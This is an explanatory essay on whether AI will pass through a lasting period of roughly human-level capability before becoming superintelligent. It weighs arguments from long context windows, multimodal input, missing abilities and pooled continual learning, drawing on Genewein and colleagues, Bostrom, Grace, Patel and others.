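# Will there be a period of roughly human-level AGI before superhuman systems? The argument from long-context, multimodal AI

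## What would count as a human-level period

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system far more capable than people on virtually all of them. Some people expect AI to take months or years to get from AGI to ASI. Others expect this human-level period to be very short or absent, partly because a machine can take in a whole codebase or hours of video at once, which no person can do.

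The length of the period matters because, given several years, researchers could study working AGI systems and use their help to make later ones safe, while governments and employers adapted. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, notes that many current safety methods consist of testing a system, finding problems and fixing them, and that a fast transition might allow only one attempt. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar worry about institutions, which would have no time in a fast transition for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts said in a 2021 podcast interview (AXRP, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*) that if the change is fast, people may have to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen after it.

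### Where the period starts and ends

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes fairly concrete start and end points for a human-level period. The period would start with AGI, when a system reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It would end with superintelligence, when a single system can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and work perhaps ten times faster than they do. Those experts would be comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, although the single system may consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

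The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without some limit like this, they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no machine would count as beating them.

The gap between these two thresholds is wide. A system that matched a good cardiologist, a good litigator and a good chip designer all at once would still fall within it. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Their "human-level" period therefore includes systems that most people would readily call superhuman.

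Other writers end the period sooner. In his short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) set the bar at a system that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant domain. Beating the best individual is presumably easier than beating ten thousand individuals in a well-run organisation. Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which would end the period later. It counts a system as superintelligent only when adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to the result. They reject this definition for their own use, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left, when they would still have to decide which results are worth having.

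The start of the period also depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists several definitions in current use. One requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work, and another, common in surveys of experts, requires a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the machine to accomplish any cognitive task a human can. Under that definition, AGI arrives only when the machine's weakest skill reaches human level. By then its other skills may be far above human level, so the period is short more or less by definition.

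The length of a human-level period can depend heavily on when we say it starts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, measured by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The period would last up to about four years if it starts at 20%, but at most a year if it starts at 100%. People who accept the whole forecast could therefore still disagree about whether there will be a human-level period.

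*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more fundamentally that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, so matching "a human" could mean almost anything. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) repeats an apocryphal story in which a park ranger says bear-proof bins are hard to design because the smartest bears overlap considerably with the dumbest tourists. *The Relativity of AGI* adds that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, because human competence reflects the narrow range of tasks that humans happened to face.

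Both points are fair, and they do rule out "human-level" as a term in a theorem. They do less damage to a question about time. A historian can ask how long a town took to become a city without a theory of cities, provided that the two population figures are stated. Genewein and colleagues take roughly this attitude, with some formal backing from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors, devised in 2007:

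Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, V(π, μ) is the system's expected performance on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the task. The sum runs over every computable task, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method exists for finding K, but the formula is useful here because it treats intelligence as a continuous scale. It doesn't define a human level. People have to choose where on the scale to put that level, and they may choose different points as long as they state their choice.

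### Continuity, duration and resemblance

Even with the endpoints fixed, people who ask whether there will be a human-level period may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether progress is continuous, with each system improving on its predecessors by about as much as past trends would suggest and no single project making a sudden leap. The second is how many months or years the period lasts. The third is whether any system will ever have a humanlike mix of abilities.

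Inconsistent terminology has made it harder to say what would count as a human-level period. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", which they describe as fast or slow. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term* objects that "slow" came to mean "smooth", apparently because Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who popularised the phrase, expected progress to be smooth and to come later. It suggests that a smooth takeoff would probably take less calendar time on average, because AI would be helping to produce more AI throughout. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* was written because people kept giving unexpected answers when asked what they meant by "fast" and "slow".

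Continuous progress can still be quick. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is steep. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware performance per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware rises by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms come to need about a third as much computation for the same result. The combined growth is a factor of 11.25, which they round down to 10, warning that each factor is uncertain.

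Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence takes a thousand times the effective compute of AGI. If effective compute grows steadily at tenfold a year, reaching superintelligence takes three years after AGI. If the ratio is only ten, it takes one year. Nobody knows the real ratio, or whether compute is the right thing to measure, so we can't infer how long the human-level period would last from smooth growth alone.

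Many people think about duration using the scale in Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. According to Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, observes that even the more gradual scenarios now under discussion run over years, not centuries. Many people who say "slow" would therefore be describing a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

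Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. The world could then spend five years between AGI and superintelligence without ever having a machine whose strengths and weaknesses looked much like a person's. Those years would count as a human-level period if the term means the time between AGI and superintelligence, but not if it means a time when AI systems are about as good as a person at everything.

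### Tokens, context and multimodal input

The claim that machines take in more than people relies on two technical terms, "token" and "multimodal". Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones, and turns each token into numbers. In English, a thousand tokens is roughly 750 words. Software can also cut an image into small square patches, a video into frames and then patches, and a sound recording into short slices, and each piece becomes one or more tokens. A multimodal model accepts several of these kinds of data, so a user can give it a film and its script together and ask where they differ.

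The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and the answer as the model writes it. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, the length of seven or eight long novels. Information outside the window affects the answer only if the model absorbed it during training or a tool retrieves it.

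A model can hold information in its weights or in its context window. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training adjusts them, and afterward they normally stay fixed. The model can still learn from material in its context window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a programmer pastes in a company's private coding rules and a few examples, the model can follow those rules even though they weren't in its training data. In a new conversation without the pasted material, it no longer has access to them.

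Language models can take in far more text than people can. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can ingest several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet, and they expect both capacities to grow with computing power. But the size of a context window sets only an upper limit on how much material can influence an answer. Researchers have to measure separately how well the model uses that material.

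### Where the dispute began

The idea that machines would not stay at the human level for long is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

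Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses the cleverest person alive. People often cite it against a human-level period, but it doesn't address how long AI would take to reach that point from the level of an ordinary person.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave reasons to expect a short climb from human-level to superhuman AI. He predicted that machines would be indistinguishable from people in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and argued that they would then combine human strengths, such as recognising patterns and drawing principles from experience, with strengths that computers already had. They would recall billions of facts exactly, share what they knew, and pass signals at close to the speed of light, at least three million times as fast as the brain's roughly one hundred metres per second. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging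 of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil gave the example of French, which one person cannot download to another but one machine could pass to billions of others. Computers at the human level would therefore "necessarily soar past it".

"Necessarily" is too strong. The three-million figure compares signal speeds, and faster signals don't make a machine think faster if it needs vastly more steps to reach the same conclusion. The point about sharing holds up better, since copying a file is easier than teaching a class. Kurzweil was also careful to say that growth rates stay finite throughout, and that the change looks like a sudden break only to people living through it.

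In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay of May 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. The essay describes two diagrams. The everyday one is a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. In the one Yudkowsky thought correct, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left, the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. Yudkowsky's reason was that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and differ by some minor tuning at most. If AI moves along this line at a roughly steady pace, it passes through the whole human range in very little time.

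Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that it looked wrong and that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, but Hofstadter's objection was reasonable. Two brains can be close in design and far apart in what they achieve, and the diagram gives no reason to think that engineers will cover equal distances on it in equal times. Judging that requires looking at how AI has moved through the human range on tasks where people have measured it.

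In the best-known statement of the short-period view, Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that the train of AI progress might not even slow down at "Humanville Station" and would probably go straight through. Grace remarked in the notes for the *Superintelligence reading group* that he gives little justification for the claim there. He justifies it in the fourth chapter, where, as Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 6*, he argues that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected the effort to rise around the human level, as investment increased and the system began to contribute to its own improvement, and thought that the resistance might well fall.

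One reason given for the falling resistance was that a machine with human-level understanding could quickly read the whole internet and so become much better. Grace was not persuaded, because a machine that could read that fast would surely have read most of the internet, and used up the gain, before it reached the human level. Another member of the reading group replied that this only changes the order of events. If a machine has superhuman speed and resources all along and lacks only the quality of human thought, it will already be beyond any person when its thinking becomes as good as a person's.

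## The argument that machines will pass human level at once because they take in more information

The reply to Grace contains the core of the information-intake argument, which no author seems to have set out in full. People tend to mention a piece of it in passing, so readers have to assemble it from its parts. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. By the time an AI system reasons as well as a person, it will already accept millions of tokens of text, sound and video at once.
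2. It will use that material about as well as a person uses something they have studied.
3. In much valuable work, the main limit on people is how much one mind can take in and hold.
4. So the first system that reasons as well as a person will beat every person at that work.
5. So the human-level period is over as it begins.

The support for these steps is uneven. Developers publish how much input their models accept, so anyone can check the capacity in step 1, but the claim about when reasoning will catch up is a forecast. Researchers have measured parts of step 2, with mixed results. Step 3 is an assumption. Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and someone who grants the first four steps can still reject the fifth.

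### An exchange in March 2024

The closest thing to a public statement of the argument is a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (March 2024). Google had announced a model with a million-token window the month before, and Douglas, one of Patel's two guests, had worked on it. Douglas described a test in which the model learned a language from material in its context. Patel said that if this was true, these models were already "in an important sense, superhuman". He explained that he couldn't keep a million tokens, such as an entire codebase, in mind while solving a problem, and said he didn't mean the models were smarter than people. Douglas generally agreed, because a model can ingest more information than a person can.

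Neither Douglas nor Patel predicted that AI would pass through the human level quickly, and some of their remarks later in the conversation give reason to doubt it. Douglas suggested that a long context might give a model a working memory that people lack, but that it might not be the key to reasoning. Patel observed that models were not necessarily at human level at combining ideas, even with all the material in context.

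Douglas also doubted that short context windows explained why AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were not yet widely used, and blamed reliability instead. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time, if its errors are independent. At 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time.

A supporter of the information-intake argument can accept all of this, because the argument depends on capacity arriving before good reasoning. This is roughly what Patel and Douglas described.

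### Context windows since Gemini 1.5

*Our next-generation model* (2024), by Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind, announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. The standard version would have a context window of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in Gemini 1.0, and selected customers could try a window of a million. A million tokens was enough for an hour of video, 11 hours of audio, 30,000 lines of code or 700,000 words.

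Google's researchers had gone further in their own tests. *The One and a Half Gemini*, a review of the launch, quotes Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind as saying that they tested up to 2 million tokens for audio, 2.8 million for video and 10 million for text. At about 258 tokens per second of video, 2.8 million tokens is about three hours. Vinyals recalled that many years earlier he had been mesmerised by networks that could model 200 tokens.

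The developers checked whether the model could find things in so much material by hiding a short statement in a long text and asking for it, a test known as "needle in a haystack". Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the statement 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, reported that performance stayed fairly steady across the whole window in a harder version with 100 hidden items.

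Finding a planted sentence is very different from understanding a text, though. *The One and a Half Gemini* describes a trial by early users in which the model summarised a long video within a minute but left out key events and got the final outcome wrong.

Nearly three years later, the largest context windows on general sale are about the same size. Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* all list about a million tokens. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* adds, citing Google's model card, that Neon's limit covers input and output combined.

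| Model | Context window | Input it accepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 tokens | Text, images | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 are input | Text, images | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 tokens, input and output together | Text, images, audio, video | NDTV Profit |

This is surprising given past growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in an article on long contexts that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year. If Google's million-token window of February 2024 had grown at that rate, it would now hold more than ten billion tokens. Cost is one likely reason windows haven't grown that much. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind chose not to release the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive to run. The million-token window, which Google limited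 to a few customers in 2024, is now standard at all three companies, and filling it costs $3 with Gemini 4 Neon or $8 with Claude Fable 5.2.

So step 1 is nearly true already. But "millions" describes laboratory tests better than products, and only Google's model, of the three in the table, takes sound and video directly.

The video limits are also tighter than "hours of video at once" suggests. The blog post *How does Gemini process videos?* calculates the limit from Google's documentation at the time. The software took one frame per second and turned each into 258 tokens. Sound added 32 tokens per second, and time stamps brought the total to about 300. At that rate, a million tokens cover just under 56 minutes of video. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives a similar limit for some of its models, about 45 minutes with sound or an hour without.

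Google can loosen this limit by using fewer tokens per frame. At 70 tokens per frame, a figure Google Cloud also lists, a million tokens would hold nearly four hours of silent video, presumably in less detail. Either way, the model gets a series of stills. Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, warns that one frame per second may miss details during rapid motion.

The same guide describes a way to work around the limits of the context window. In what Google calls agentic mode, some of its models search a video's timeline and transcript and load only the parts needed to answer a question. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves answer quality by about 7%. Anthropic has taken a comparable approach with text. It reported that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its results by using its own notes.

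Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At roughly ten tokens a line, the project is about 5 million tokens, which is more than the context window holds, so the system must have worked through it in parts.

These methods strengthen the argument by showing that a small context window doesn't limit how much material a system can work through. They also weaken it, because people too look things up and keep notes when they have more material than they can hold in their heads. To the extent that machines work this way, their advantage over people is speed rather than the ability to hold everything in mind at once.

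### Learning Kalamang from a book

Douglas's example used Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. It is almost absent from the internet, so a language model can't have learned it in training. This makes it a good test of step 2, because whatever the model can do with Kalamang must come from the material in its context.

Researchers had already built a benchmark around the language, called Machine Translation from One Book. Google's *What is a long context window?* describes how the company's developers put an entire grammar manual and some example sentences into the context, then asked for translations. They also included a simple word list. Without these materials, according to Dean, the model's translations were almost random. With them, it scored 58.3 when translating from English into Kalamang, compared with 45.8 for the best earlier model and 57.0 for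 a person who had learned from the same materials. The scores use a scale called ChrF, which goes up to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation.

Douglas told Patel that the model had learned the language better than a human expert could in a couple of months. Google claimed only that the model translated at a similar level to a person learning from the same content. Google's claim fits the scores better, since a lead of 1.3 points is small.

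*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) raised several problems with the comparison. Each test set had only 50 sentences, which were short and easy. The person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Google also collected human ratings, but the rater was the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang and was judging their own translations alongside the model's.

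They then asked which part of the book had helped. The grammar runs to about 500 pages and mixes explanations of the language with more than a thousand example sentences and their English translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the model that Google had tested. They pooled the test sentences into one set of 100 and scored the results with ChrF++, a version of the scale that also takes word order into account. The scores are therefore not comparable with Google's. These are their results for translation into Kalamang:

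| Material in the context | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 |
| Grammatical explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 |
| A small selection of the example sentences | 800 | 38.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the book's example sentences. Adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and slightly lowered the score for translation into English. A selection of examples less than a hundredth as long as the book led to a higher score than the whole book did. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small, conventional translation model on the book's example sentences, and it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the entire grammar.

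The model's translations were about as good as a person's, but it probably didn't study the book as a person would. Someone learning a language from a grammar presumably learns a good deal from the explanations. This grammar was written for linguists, though, and few people would enjoy learning from it. The model could also use grammatical information in a better form. When asked to tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, it did up to 8% better with a long, standardised list of grammatical features than with the whole book.

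Other evidence supports step 2 better. Douglas told Patel that when developers gave the model millions of tokens from a codebase, its prediction of the next token of code improved by an amount that would normally require a much larger model. Newer models also do well on harder tests of long-context reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on one that runs up to a million tokens. The Kalamang result is still the one people cite as evidence that a model learned something as well as a person did, but it supports a narrower claim, that the model could imitate patterns from examples about as well as a person could translate after studying the same book.

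### How much work depends on reading

A person reading 250 words a minute takes about five hours to read a 75,000-word book. A language model can process the same book, about 100,000 tokens, in seconds. If the model takes ten seconds, it is 1,800 times as fast as the person. Processing the book with Gemini 4 Neon costs 30 cents. Its context window holds ten such books, which would take a person 50 hours to read.

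The model also has every word available while the book stays in its context window. The person will understand the book well but remember little of its exact wording, and might not notice that a figure in the second chapter contradicts one in the ninth.

This gives step 3 its most persuasive examples, because some discoveries may depend on reading two things that nobody has read together. One reader of *The One and a Half Gemini* imagined a context window large enough to hold PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and wondered what a model might find there that an ordinary literature review could not. No scientist can read millions of papers, and specialists in different fields seldom read each other's work. If combining those papers would reveal cures or new materials, a machine that reasoned only as well as a good scientist could find many of them.

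Most work involves more than reading, however. Suppose an analyst spends 40 hours on a report, five of them reading. A machine that reads instantly and does everything else at the analyst's pace would finish in 35 hours. If 36 of the 40 hours were spent reading, it would finish in four. The strength of step 3 depends on which case is more typical of valuable work, and the argument's supporters have offered examples but not the estimate they would need. A chemist waiting for a reaction to finish or a manager trying to calm two angry colleagues would gain little from reading faster.

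People also hold more information than the comparison with a book suggests. Epoch AI estimated that someone at work reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 in words, or roughly 100,000 in total. On that estimate, a million-token context window holds about ten days of a worker's reading and thinking, while an experienced employee draws on years of it, having forgotten most of the details but kept what turned out to be useful.

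The window fills even faster if a developer records a job as it happens on a screen. Epoch AI calculated that, at 250 tokens an image and two images per second, a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer use, ten million cover six hours, and ten billion would cover eight months. Its researchers think that windows of that size could let AI systems learn on the job, and that the obstacles don't look insurmountable. Until something like that works, a machine has a huge advantage with material that somebody can paste in, and a much smaller one, or none, with knowledge that an employee picks up over years and never writes down.

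### Intake and the other advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power or better hardware. Only two concern taking in information: fast input and output, and a large capacity for working memory and memorisation.

The remaining four concern speed of thought and copying. Engineers can make a system think faster by speeding up each step or by running many lines of thought in parallel. They can move it from one computer to another, perhaps while it is running. They can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or add copies as needed. Copies can also share what they learn, which is the basis of a separate argument for a short human-level period.

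People who argue that AI will soon pass the human level often fail to separate the two groups. Ten thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working at ten times human speed, would be formidable even if each could hold no more in mind than an ordinary engineer. That is a reason to expect a short human-level period, but it doesn't depend on context windows. The information-intake argument has to show that a single system, running at an ordinary speed, would be superhuman because of what it takes in.

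Narrow intake may also have helped people think. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who notes that the human brain processes a great deal internally but exchanges information with the world only slowly. Because people can't take in or pass on every detail, he argues, they have to build deep models of the world and of each other, and think in abstractions. A machine with fast input and output is under less pressure to do this and might never learn to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they consider it unclear whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, step 2 becomes harder to reach as intake grows, since a system that can keep every detail has less need to work out which ones matter.

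### Whether the conclusion follows

If the first three steps hold, step 4 follows fairly easily for the work that step 3 describes. If two lawyers reason equally well, most clients would hire the one who has read every document in the case. The move to step 5 is harder and depends on how one defines the start and end of the human-level period.

The starting point matters because a large intake of information can make up for weaker reasoning. In an open-book exam, a candidate with every relevant book open at the right page can match the average score while reasoning less well than the average candidate. Similarly, a system with superhuman intake could match the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is where Genewein and colleagues place AGI, while its reasoning was still somewhat below a person's. Its intake would already be part of the reason it counted as human-level, so the same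 advantage could not be added again to make it superhuman. Grace makes a similar objection to Bostrom about reading the internet.

Under that definition, taking in more information than a person can makes the human-level period start earlier. How long the period lasts depends on how fast the system's other abilities improve. Step 5 looks much stronger if the period starts only when the system's reasoning alone is as good as a person's. By then, its performance using all the material it can take in would be well above a person's, as Grace's critic in the reading group argued. The two sides could be describing the same system in the same year but using different definitions.

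Step 4 also does not establish that the human-level period would be over. It concerns only work limited by how much one person can hold in mind, while superintelligence requires superiority at virtually everything. A system could find every contradiction in a million tokens of contracts and still be an average negotiator.

People have long got around the limits of a single mind by dividing material among many. No one at a large drug company has read all of the company's documents, yet the company develops drugs. By Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence must outperform an organisation of this kind, made up of tens of thousands of experts who together can read far more than a million tokens. At five hours per book, 10,000 people could read 80,000 books, or about 8 billion tokens, in a 40-hour working week.

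An organisation loses a lot of information when its members explain things to one another. They forget, simplify and misunderstand, and two people who each know half of an answer may never meet. A single system with all the information in its context would avoid those losses, which is probably the best reason to think that taking in more information could make a machine more capable than organisations as well as individuals. But the system would need to hold roughly what the organisation holds, and 8 billion tokens is 8,000 times today's largest commercial context windows.

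## Two other arguments for a short period: late missing abilities and pooled learning

People who doubt that a long context window is enough can still expect a short human-level period, for either of two reasons that don't require AI to do AI research. Some think that AI lacks one important ability, and that whichever system gains it will immediately be superhuman because it will already have all the others. Others point out that copies of a model could each learn a different job and then combine what they have learned.

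### One missing ability

Today's models know far more than any person, write faster than anyone can type, and can hold several novels' worth of text at once. Suppose they fall short of AGI because they lack one thing, such as the ability to learn a job by doing it. Developers will presumably add that ability to a system that has all the rest, so the first AGI will already have superhuman knowledge, speed and memory.

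How far this argument applies depends on whether current AI is missing an ability. If developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods, each model will take on somewhat longer and harder work than the last, and at some point, however briefly, models will be about as capable as people. If developers need a new idea, AI's other advantages over people will keep growing while they look for it. So someone who thinks that current AI lacks something basic has reason to expect AGI later, but also to expect a shorter human-level period, which makes this view less reassuring than people often find it.

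Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, does think something basic is missing. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he predicted that current approaches would "go some distance and then peter out". People generalise much more reliably than models do, and Sutskever said a lot depends on understanding why. He did not conclude that the change would be sudden, and he expected any company with such a system to release it gradually.

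The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated the size of the possible jump in a reply to an essay by Patel on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). The missing ability here is sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that developers would soon be using 10^27 to train a single model, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, and needed no more computation than a brain to do so, would therefore be vastly superhuman almost at once.

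Greenblatt inferred that AI systems will either learn less efficiently than people or use more computation on each example. Experience also limits learning, because 3,300 lifetimes of computation helps only if the model has comparable experience to learn from.

### A new learning algorithm

The most radical supporters of the missing-ability argument think that language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of learning algorithm will replace them. They point to the human brain, whose design has hardly changed since people were hunter-gatherers but has produced farming, physics and rockets. They conclude that an algorithm that can learn more or less anything must exist, and that engineers haven't found it. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which suggests that the algorithm is fairly simple.

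They expect such a system to spend little time at the human level because of how it would learn. Language models learn mostly by imitating what people have written, which brings them quickly to roughly what people know but may not take them much further. A system that learned from its own experience would have to work everything out for itself, and might look useless beside language models for years. By the time it could do anything they couldn't, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. Supporters usually compare it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. In their account, getting such a program to a skilled player's level was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work. Some supporters think the new kind of AI could go from its first impressive results to superintelligence in two years at most, perhaps within a single training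 run.

The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it or that the first working version will be any good. AlphaZero is also a generous comparison, because it could play millions of games against itself and see who had won. Nobody can rerun an election that way to find out which speech won it. As Patel observes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, simulating the whole world is much harder than simulating Go.

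Grace's objection to Bostrom also applies here, since speed, knowledge and copying may help AI reach the human level rather than surpass it. Supporters of a short period reasonably reply that gradual progress requires some ingredient that improves slowly, and they can't see which one would let a new kind of system do impressive work yet keep it below superintelligence for years. One candidate is experience in particular jobs, which takes time to collect however good the algorithm is.

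### Longer input as the missing ability

In another version of the argument, the missing abilities are longer context and real multimodality. Its supporters think current models already reason well enough to count as generally intelligent. The models fall short because they receive mostly text and still images, and because on a long project they regularly lose everything except a summary of their earlier work. An intelligent person working under those conditions would make many of the same mistakes.

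In the information-intake argument, longer input takes AI past the human level, but here it brings AI up to that level. The period could still be short, because a model that already surpassed people in knowledge and speed would become superhuman once it could take in longer input.

But the ability to handle more input is unlikely to arrive all at once. Developers can extend a context window from one million tokens to two, or sample five video frames a second instead of one, and each change would let a model handle somewhat longer or faster-moving work. So if only input is missing, progress toward AGI should be fairly smooth, at a pace that depends partly on how much long contexts cost to run.

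### Whether missing abilities arrive by degrees

Other missing abilities may also arrive gradually. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 was already good at it in 2020, and developers are still improving that ability. Patel expects learning on the job to follow the same course, with a first version soon and human-level performance perhaps five to ten years away. Competing companies have good reason to release a half-working version early. Rivals would then study, copy and slightly improve it, so Patel doesn't expect the first company to gain a large lead.

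Replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* described possible intermediate stages. Developers would retrain a model on recent work every week, then every day, and eventually replace this improvised method with a more elegant one. In the scenario, this all happens within a year.

Gradual improvement in an ability can also have sudden effects. Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued that automating all of an AI researcher's job is probably worth far more than automating 90 to 99% of it. As long as a person still has to do the last part, the project can't go faster than that person.

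### Copies that pool what they learn

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models. People become useful at work by practising, examining their failures and picking up small improvements. A model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends.

If models could learn on the job, a company could send copies of one model into thousands of different jobs and merge what they learned, which is impossible with people. Patel wrote that such an AI "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even with no further progress in its algorithms. If 10,000 copies worked for a year and nothing was lost in merging, the model would gain 10,000 years of experience, or 250 careers of 40 years each.

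Sutskever shares Patel's view that continual learning matters. He told Patel that a human being is not an AGI, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it when needed. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. If AGI is defined by what a system can already do, such a system might not count as AGI when it is released. The human-level period would begin as copies of it learned their jobs, and could end quickly if they pooled their knowledge.

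The claim about merging is Patel's, however. When he asked Sutskever whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, Sutskever said that very rapid economic growth was possible, but its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds. Patel expects businesses to adopt such systems quickly. In his December essay, he quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who suggests that AGI could fit into an economy straight away, as skilled immigrants do.

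### How merging could work

*Continual learning* can mean changing a model's weights or changing what it stores outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional work, covers both with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, s is the stored material, such as notes and saved procedures, and e is the system's experience. The update rule U takes all three and produces new weights, new stored material, or both. In pooled learning, e comes from many copies instead of one.

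Copies could share gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how to change each weight so that the model does better on a given piece of work. Each copy would compute its own gradient, and a central computer would average the gradients and update the model that all the copies use. Developers already train large models across thousands of chips in much this way. But averaging dilutes rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand learns something, its lesson changes the weights by a thousandth as much as it would have alone. Lessons can also conflict. If one employer wants dates written day first and another wants month first, the average helps neither, unless the model also learns to tell the employers apart.

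Sharing records is simpler. The weights stay fixed, and each copy writes what it has learned to a store that the others can search. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents could learn this way from feedback on their ordinary work. Two models also benefited from each other's records, so an organisation could give such records to any of its agents.

Records hold only what someone can put into words. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student written notes on the mistakes. He has also seen Claude Code, a programming agent, undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because a summary of the session left out the reason for it.

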